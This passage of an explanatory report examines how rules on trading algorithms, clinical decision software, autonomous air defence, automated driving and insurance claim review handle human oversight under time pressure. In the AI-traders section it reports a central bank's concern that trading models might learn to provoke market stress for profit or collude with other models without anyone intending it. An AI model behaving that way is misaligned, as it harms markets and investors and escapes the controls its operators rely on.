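None of these delays would give a person time to review trades. A five-minute pause in a single share is more than 800,000 times as long as the delay at IEX. If every exchange had used IEX's cable in August 2012, each of Knight's orders would have arrived 350 microseconds later, and SMARS would have made practically the same trades. Auctions every tenth of a second would have divided the 45 minutes into 27,000 rounds. The proposals are meant to reduce one machine's unfair advantage over another, and microseconds are enough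 for that. For human review, people need minutes to react or must set a limit beforehand.

### AI traders

Officials have recently begun to ask whether these controls will work for trading systems that use AI. ESMA points out that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but applies the existing rules to these systems and does not propose new ones. The EU's AI Act adds little because it does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes, however, that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

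Most of the older controls should carry over well. A $2 million limit blocks the next order whether a simple formula or a neural network produced it, and nobody needs to understand the model to enforce the limit. When firms set the limits, though, ESMA asks them to consider what kinds of signals their AI might produce.

Testing is harder to carry over. RTS 6 requires tests before a firm makes a substantial change to an algorithm, which works only if someone can tell when a change has happened. A model that adjusts itself a little every day may never change substantially at any one time, yet after a year it may trade quite differently from the version the firm tested. ESMA warns about this accumulation of small changes and suggests that firms consider retesting when they retrain a model. It also expects compliance staff to understand in general how the algorithms work, and the firm to be able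 to explain how AI affects their decisions. This may be difficult with the most complex models.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that if many firms use similar models, they may take similar positions and sell at the same time. The committee also suggested that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely, or learn to collude with other models without anyone intending it.

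Limits at individual firms do not address these risks well. If 50 firms each sell $100 million of shares, each may be well within its own limit while together they sell $5 billion. Each firm would have a working kill switch but no obvious reason to use it. A market-wide halt might help if prices fell sharply enough, but collusion could keep prices slightly worse for months without triggering any of these controls.

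Some AI trading may also fall outside the rules. According to ESMA, software that only informs a trader of an opportunity is not algorithmic trading, as long as no algorithm helps carry out the trade. If hundreds of traders ask similar AI models what to sell and then type in the orders themselves, they could still all sell together, though over an afternoon instead of a few seconds. RTS 6 would not require their firms to have a kill switch or a five-second alert for those trades, although ESMA expects even firms that trade by hand to have some protection against mistaken orders.

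## Medical software for urgent decisions

The EU's trading rules mostly exclude software that only advises a trader. US law is similarly lenient towards some software that only advises doctors and nurses, provided they can check the advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, thinks they probably can't check it when a decision is urgent. Its rule therefore depends on how much time the clinician has, not on how fast the software runs.

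### The four criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some "clinical decision support" software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, lists four criteria, and the developer must intend the software to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
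2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or more general, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about a patient.

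Software that advises clinicians but fails any one of these criteria is a device. Its maker then faces the requirements described in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, which include review before sale, labelling, registration and quality controls.

The first criterion applies regardless of urgency, so a program that analyses brain scans is a device even if the radiologist has a week to check its work. Urgency matters mainly for software that works from a patient's records, such as diagnoses, written reports and single test results.

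None of the four criteria mentions time. The FDA added it when it interpreted them.

### How the FDA brought in time

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A clinician in a hurry has no time to consider other information and is more likely to do what the software suggests. The FDA concluded that such software directs the clinician instead of making a recommendation. In its 2019 draft, the agency had instead considered whether software "informs" or "drives" treatment, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022).

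In January 2026 the FDA removed urgency from its interpretation of the third criterion and moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth. It now reasons that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for the software's advice.

Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. Epstein Becker Green wrote in *Stranger Things* (National Law Review, 2026) that the FDA had loosened some of its earlier positions, and listed the removal of urgency from the third criterion among the main edits. Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions had not changed. Polsinelli noted in *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) that one passage still excluded urgent software under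 the third criterion, and suggested that this might be an oversight. It was, and the FDA deleted the wording on 29 January.

The guidance supports Covington. In the 2022 version, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics, the sentence about insufficient time already appears under the fourth criterion (*FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*). Urgent software used to fail two criteria and now clearly fails one, which is enough to make it a device. The third criterion may still apply too, since several examples of urgent software in the current version fail "Criterion 3 or 4" (Innolitics' transcription, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026).

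The change may still help a developer argue that its software meets the criteria. The FDA allows other ways of meeting the fourth criterion, as long as the clinician can review the basis for the advice. A company might test its software with emergency doctors and show that they can check a recommendation in the two minutes they have. Under the 2022 guidance, that evidence would not have helped with the third criterion, because urgency alone disqualified the software. The guidance also isn't binding, so a court could interpret the statute differently.

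The fourth criterion is a better legal basis for the rule, because urgency limits the time for independent review but doesn't change whether advice is a recommendation.

### The FDA's examples

The guidance includes several pairs of similar tools that the FDA treats differently.

| Subject | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
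| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death and complications within 90 days and one year of surgery | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The tools in the middle column are not strictly exempt, because each gives a single recommendation and the FDA still reads the third criterion as requiring more than one. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has said it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

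The heart disease pair is the clearest comparison because only the time frame of the prediction differs. Both tools use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to strain on the heart. If the long-term tool reports a high risk, the doctor can look up the evidence, repeat the test and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the short-term tool predicts a heart attack by tomorrow, the doctor may have to act before checking the evidence or repeating the test. The lung transplant pair is less informative because the second tool also uses different data, which might make it a device under the first criterion anyway.

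Both heart tools could produce an answer in a millisecond. Slowing down the 24-hour tool would not take it outside the device rules, and it would make review harder. If a patient needs treatment within an hour, software that takes one minute leaves the doctor 59 minutes to check its advice, while software that takes 40 minutes leaves 20. Lower latency gives the doctor more time to intervene because the deadline depends on the patient's illness, whereas in trading and facial recognition it usually leaves people less time.

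### What counts as urgent

The FDA has never defined "time-critical". The closest it comes to a number is its 24-hour example, where 24 hours is the period in which the patient might have a cardiovascular event. The doctor might have to respond within minutes. The example is easy to misread. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarises it as covering recommendations that need an immediate response, "e.g., within 24 hours". The guidance also does not say how the FDA would treat a prediction for the next three days.

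Other examples make the boundary less clear. One is software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate and blood pressure. The FDA regards it as supporting time-critical decisions, but doesn't specify the period the prediction covers. The FDA says software that suggests intravenous fluids for a hospital patient, based on daily blood tests, can be exempt if it meets the fourth criterion. A doctor could reasonably think the decision about fluids is more urgent than the one about heart failure.

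The criteria also depend on the developer's intended use of the software, but the time available to check its output varies from day to day. A list of treatment options for pneumonia may be easy to check in a quiet clinic and almost impossible to check in a crowded emergency department. The FDA considers how urgent the decision is, but not how many recommendations the clinician has to check. A doctor with 20 routine recommendations to check in a ten-minute break has 30 seconds for each, even if none of the patients needs treatment that day.

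### Whether more time prevents deference

The FDA's argument assumes that urgency makes automation bias worse. The only source the agency cites on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings, which Cooley criticises for predating the widespread use of smartphones. In a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy asked what evidence the agency had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients.

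Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved performance overall, but in 7% of cases it led experts to abandon a correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it did seem to make the errors worse, because hurried experts relied more heavily on the bad advice.

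*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which also examines pathology, reports that participants relied more on AI under time pressure. Time pressure clearly hurt their performance when they worked alone, but the decline was less evident when they had AI advice. This complicates the FDA's case, because the software may be most useful in an emergency, when a clinician may also be least able to catch its mistakes.

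These results are fairly good support for treating urgent software with more care, but estimating tumour cells in an online experiment is very different from treating a stroke. The results also suggest that extra time does not stop people from deferring to software. A clinician with plenty of time may still accept a wrong recommendation, and some insurance reviewers approve decisions without reading the file.

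The FDA's fourth criterion partly addresses this problem by requiring that clinicians have enough information as well as enough time. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram is still a device, even though the decision isn't urgent and the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The doctor cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation or judge whether the results apply to other patients. The criterion does not require anyone to show that clinicians actually use that time and information.

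### The industry petition

In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, healthcare providers, insurers and patient organisations, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance. According to MedTech Dive, the coalition asked the agency to accept that software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment and still be exempt, and that use in urgent decisions would not automatically make it a device.

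According to Fox in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*, the coalition's main arguments were that the FDA's own records showed no public health problem, that the guidance ignored the wording of the statute, and that the public had not had a proper chance to comment. The coalition also accused the agency of avoiding a procedure Congress had provided, which lets the government bring an exempt type of software back under regulation if, after notice and public comment, it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

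The last argument was somewhat persuasive when the FDA was stretching the word "recommendations" to exclude urgent advice, but it is less persuasive against the fourth criterion. If a clinician has no time to review the software's advice, the software was never exempt, so the government does not need a special procedure to regulate it.

The FDA denied the petition on 17 January 2025. Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) reports that the agency defended its interpretation as faithful to the plain language of the law, citing the plural "recommendations". The agency answered the charge that it was impeding new products by saying that "innovation is meaningless" without assurance that devices are safe and effective. A year later, the FDA gave the coalition much of what it wanted on single recommendations, but it kept the same result for urgent decisions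 under a different explanation.

Critics also warned that regulation would keep useful tools from patients. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argued that the policy could hold back AI that combines the many kinds of data in a patient's health record. Polsinelli adds that developers may limit what their products do to avoid being regulated as device makers. A company could sell the long-term heart tool but drop the 24-hour version, leaving emergency doctors without such a tool.

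These predictions don't measure how many tools came late or never, but the harm they describe is real. If a sound tool would save one life a week, a six-month review would lead to about 26 preventable deaths. If the tool is unsound, the review keeps it away from patients whose doctors would have had no time to spot its mistakes. Nobody can tell whether a tool is sound without testing it. Some companies preferred a clear rule. MedTech Dive reports that Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found the clarity of the 2022 guidance helpful.

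### Testing before sale

Classifying urgent software as a medical device moves much of the checking to before the sale, when experts have time to examine the evidence. It does not ban the software or slow it down in the hospital. Pre-trade limits work similarly, since managers take the time to set them in advance.

In its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, which Ropes & Gray summarises, the FDA recommends that companies explain where their training data came from, test the software on separate data, generally from different clinical sites, and check whether it performs worse for some groups of patients. For some devices, the FDA is also interested in how well clinicians perform with the software compared with working alone. For an urgent tool, that comparison would be most useful if the clinicians had as little time as they would in a real emergency. The draft was still not final in October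 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency planned to finalise it over the coming year.

Testing in advance cannot fully replace a review of the individual case. Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. The software detects 80% of those with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about 30% of its alerts are right. Tests before sale can establish these rates and help the hospital decide whether the alert is worth having, but a nurse would still need more information to know which of the 135 flagged patients have sepsis.

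The rates can also change after the sale, when a hospital's patients or records change. The draft guidance therefore suggests that companies monitor performance, but the FDA does not regard monitoring as a substitute for testing before sale. In April 2026 it refused to exempt certain radiology software from review before sale, including programs that sort urgent scans and notify doctors. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency also rejected the argument that a company's earlier clearance was enough, since this might not show that the company was proficient in developing such software.

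The FDA is considering how to test generative AI, which can produce a different answer each time. It published a discussion paper for public comment in August 2026. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that some devices might have to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that healthcare providers have lobbied for the makers to be responsible for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

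The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes an FDA proposal to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The Chamber supports that approach but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Neither factor measures time directly, but urgency could affect the first, because a device that only gives advice is acting almost independently if the doctor has no time to do anything but follow it.

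## Air defence and automated driving

A doctor with an hour to treat a patient has time to check the software's advice, but a soldier watching a missile approach, or a driver whose car is about to hit someone, may be physically unable to react in time. The rules for weapons and cars deal with this differently. US military policy exempts some fast defensive weapons from an extra review before troops may use them. An international rule on automated driving usually gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself, and a US rule will require new cars to brake without waiting for the driver.

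### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. It requires most of these weapons to pass a senior review twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them, and three top officials must approve the weapon each time. Before fielding, they check, among other things, that operators can switch it off and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot, although CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that people often assume it does.

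Some weapons are exempt from this review. The table compares the exemption for air defence in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) with the one in its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). To be exempt under either directive, a weapon has to meet every condition in that directive's column.

| Condition | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A person supervises the weapon | An operator supervises the weapon |
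| Targets | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning military equipment |
| Purpose | Local defence against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same |
| What it protects | Manned installations, and manned platforms such as ships | Installations with personnel, and platforms with people on board |
| Position of the weapon | On board, if it protects a platform | On board or elsewhere on a network |

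The 2023 directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation", but the terms seem to describe different problems. One missile may arrive too soon for anyone to check it, or many may arrive together and overload the crew. Suppose a radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The crew has about 67 seconds before it arrives. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, they can check four missiles in that time, but checking ten would take two and a half minutes.

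The 2023 text also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against materiel targets, even when the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. Analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The reasons for letting a ship's defences act quickly hardly apply to this exemption, since the attack may be slow and nobody is on board the defended craft.

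Exempt weapons still need ordinary approval, realistic testing and a legal review, and officials should document why the exemption applies. The operator must also be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. This condition is hard to meet because these weapons exist to act when people are too slow. In a long attack, a crew may see the first shot go wrong and prevent the second, but may have no chance to stop the first.

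### The case for sparing these weapons

Sailors can die if a ship's defences wait for approval and a missile gets through. The exemption limits the danger of firing without approval by covering only weapons that fire at equipment, protect something nearby and have a supervisor. These weapons are also familiar, as Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defensive systems of this kind in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015).

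This is a good argument for letting the weapon fire without human approval, but a weaker one for skipping the senior review. The review happens long before any battle, so the speed of the battle does not reduce the time available for it. The FDA draws the opposite conclusion about urgent medical software and requires more testing in advance. The better case for the exemption is that officials already understand these defences well and the conditions keep their use narrow.

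The exemption may also have made little practical difference, at least in the directive's first seven years. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review, so other autonomous weapons had not been receiving it either.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. Its crew can approve each shot or let the computer fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

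The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. Its two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading towards them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

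The crew could have used that minute better with more information. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the Patriot's electronic challenge, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare their radar picture with anyone else's. The Patriot's computer also used very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, because its designers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq might have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

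The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. Waiting would therefore probably have saved two lives. But the crew did not know that, and if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired at it, damaging it but hurting no one. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

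Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the third incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, the army added a human step by having Patriot crews keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone readied them. When a false track of an incoming ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be readied, apparently without meaning them to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode and fired at once. The people who readied the launchers did not realise that this would release the shot.

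The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). It blamed poor electronic identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between Patriot batteries and the wider air defence network, and a way of operating that relied too much on automation. The army had designed that approach for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

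With that imbalance, even rare mistakes matter. Suppose the system recognised all nine missiles but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false warnings, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. In a war with 900 missiles and the number of friendly flights unchanged, fewer than one warning in 200 would be wrong. The same software running at the same speed might therefore be dangerous to trust in the first war but reasonably safe in the second.

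The board recommended giving operators more control and better displays and training, which is good evidence that short decision times were only part of the problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, far longer than a trader has in a flash crash, but the classification they saw was wrong and they had nothing to check it against.

The exemption's ban on selecting people as targets would not have protected any of those killed, because a Patriot selects an aircraft, which counts as equipment even with a crew inside. A senior review before fielding might have questioned the broad missile criteria, but only if the reviewers had anticipated a war in which almost everything in the air was friendly.

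### Objections to the directive

Human Rights Watch accepts that the exemption for time-critical and saturation attacks "may be legitimate". But its analysis mistakenly describes the exempt weapons as semi-autonomous, meaning that an operator selects the targets. The exempt weapons select their own targets, so the concession may not extend to them.

Its stronger objections concern the rest of the directive. A weapon that targets people can still pass the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review for "urgent military need". The 2012 text excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause dropped that exclusion, although another part of the directive still requires legal reviews. Urgency can therefore remove scrutiny both when a weapon is used, because an attack leaves little time, and when it is bought, because the military wants it soon. Removing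 scrutiny at the buying stage is harder to justify, since a few weeks' delay in buying a weapon is very different from a few seconds' delay in using it.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the government intends the phrase to be flexible because the right level differs between weapons and situations. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists the time available among the factors that affect the right level. Considering time is sensible when an incoming enemy missile limits it, but it also means that a military could lower the standard by choosing to fight faster.

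A crew defending a ship cannot control how fast a missile approaches, whereas commanders planning an air strike can often choose when to launch it. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control as AI does more of the target identification and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the time pressure comes from the attacking side's own software, the commander may be able to relieve it by waiting.

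### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum directs the military to adopt AI faster but does not mention the air defence exemption. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days.

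Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary on 12 June that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking an ally to get that ally to stop hosting US forces.

Congress may also put some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review process into law, require weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. These measures would not give a Patriot crew more time to decide, but records of false classifications could help engineers correct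 the criteria before the next war.

### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h. The EU and Japan apply the regulation, but the United States does not.

When the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, such as roadworks or the end of the motorway, it must prompt the driver to take over. The table shows what happens if the driver does not respond, assuming the car keeps travelling at 130 km/h until it begins to stop.

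| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Asks the driver to take over | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on its hazard lights and begins to stop | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at the normal limit of 4 m/s² | 524 m |

For a foreseeable event, such as its motorway exit, the car has to request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before getting there if the driver doesn't respond. If the car or its driving system has a severe failure, it may begin to stop at once. The ten seconds are the minimum time for the driver to respond, and the car keeps driving while it waits.

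If the car is about to hit something, it must brake or swerve on its own instead of waiting ten seconds, with full braking force if necessary. In the regulation's model, a careful human driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk, and the brakes begin to act 0.75 seconds later. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 42 metres in those 1.15 seconds. Asking the driver for permission would use up much of the distance in which the car could slow down.

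The car also has to check that the driver is available, for example by monitoring eye and head movements. These checks begin before the car needs the driver to take over. If the driver seems to be asleep, the car warns them and then asks them to take over.

### How long drivers actually take

Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, well under the ten seconds that Regulation 157 allows. But averages for different groups of drivers and situations ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone. Times also varied more within the slower groups, and a safety rule has to work for slow drivers as well as average ones.

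Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied non-urgent takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). Their 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control in a simulator. The slowest may have been able to react sooner, since nothing dangerous was happening, but not every driver resumes control within ten seconds of a non-urgent request.

Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. A driver could therefore take the wheel within the ten-second deadline and still drive badly for the next half-minute.

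A newer review, Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022), combined 51 experiments. Drivers performed worse after doing another task, particularly one that used the same abilities as driving, such as watching a video. The researchers found only weak evidence that shorter deadlines made takeovers worse. Extra information during the takeover made no difference, at least in the forms that experimenters had tried.

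Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants know that something is likely to happen. It supports the view that ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but not that they will always understand what is happening on the road by then. Regulation 157 handles this better than a simple deadline would, because the car stops if the driver doesn't respond. A driver who responds too soon may be the harder case, since the car gives control to someone who has only just looked up.

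A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash, so the amended regulation lets suitable cars change lanes to stop somewhere safer. The rule still gives the human more time to respond, and the car can stop itself if they don't.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

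The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph and was about 110 metres away. Even with a delay of a second and a half before braking, the car could have stopped in less than 60 metres at 7 m/s², the hardest braking that Uber's software allowed.

But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

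The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, because false alarms had been making test cars brake hard. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the supervisor was supposed to take over. But the system did not warn her until the second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still travelling at about 40 mph.

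Even after the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely, and by then it could not. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might still have cut the collision speed to below 20 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. A collision at that speed is much easier to survive than one at 39 mph, the speed at which the car hit her.

The supervisor had spent much of the trip looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash and braked after it. The investigators concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of supervisors and a lack of measures to keep them alert. Uber had removed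 the second employee from its test cars a few months earlier. A camera recorded the supervisors, but managers rarely checked the videos.

The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. This seems hard on her, because Uber relied on a bored person to react within seconds on a route she had driven many times. Still, the software's speed did not stop her from doing the job, since the danger was visible long enough for her to react if she had been looking.

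Volvo built the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were Volvo's own, but the investigators included them in their report. The results suggest that a simple system allowed to act at once could have done better than a sophisticated one that had to wait for a person.

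### A rule that requires faster-than-human braking

In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US car safety standards, issued *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The rule requires new cars and light trucks to warn the driver of a coming collision and to brake if the driver does nothing or brakes too gently. In tests, a car must avoid touching the vehicle in front at speeds of up to 62 mph. It must also brake for pedestrians, in daylight and in the dark, at speeds of up to 45 mph, a range that includes the speed of the car in Tempe.

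NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. At 62 mph, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels more than 40 metres before the brakes begin to work. If a computer reacted in a fifth of a second, the car would travel less than six metres. In this case the fast reaction is what makes the system safer, so requiring human approval would defeat the purpose of the rule.

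False alarms are the main danger, as they were for Uber. NHTSA addressed them with two advance tests, in which a car must drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars without braking sharply. The tests cover only a small part of what a car may meet, but they show an alternative to delaying every emergency response for a second check.

As of December 2026, manufacturers do not yet have to comply with the 2024 rule, which gave most of them until September 2029. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, argued that available technology could not reliably meet the no-contact requirement. In November 2024, NHTSA largely refused to change the rule, and the Alliance challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025. Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking because manufacturers voluntarily promised it in 2016, but these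 systems may not meet the new standard.

### When a machine can safely wait

Braking and firing a missile can both save lives if they happen quickly enough, but firing by mistake does far more harm than braking by mistake. A car that brakes for a shadow may startle its passengers or cause a rear-end collision, and the driver can usually drive on afterwards. An interceptor's strike on an aircraft can't be undone. It therefore makes sense to let a car brake on weaker evidence than a Patriot system should need before it fires.

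A car can also often do something moderately safe, such as slowing down, while it waits for a person to respond, and Regulation 157 depends on this. A ship under missile attack has no such option, since holding fire may be as dangerous as firing. Its crew can still prepare by fixing identification equipment, sharing radar pictures and switching to automatic mode only when they expect a heavy attack.

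A rule requiring every automated system to wait before acting would probably have saved the Tornado's crew. But the software in Tempe already had such a delay, and it used up most of the time the car had left to slow down.

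## Insurance denials reviewed in about a second

Over two months in early 2022, doctors at the US insurer Cigna signed more than 300,000 refusals to pay for medical tests and treatments, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to a 2023 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Nobody needed a fast decision, because the patients had already received the care and the only question was who would pay for it.

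### How the process worked

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its staff drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justify each one. When a doctor sends in a bill, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If the two match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial as "not medically necessary" and passes it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide claims.

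Many states require a doctor to make the decision when an insurer denies a claim for medical reasons. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because he had bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna would not pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to prove without a test. An independent reviewer read his medical record and decided in his favour seven months after the test.

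The process saved money because proper reviews are expensive. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost $200 per claim, Cigna would have spent $3.6 million to save $2.4 million. So the realistic alternative to a one-second denial was often to pay the claim.

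### Where the 1.2 seconds comes from

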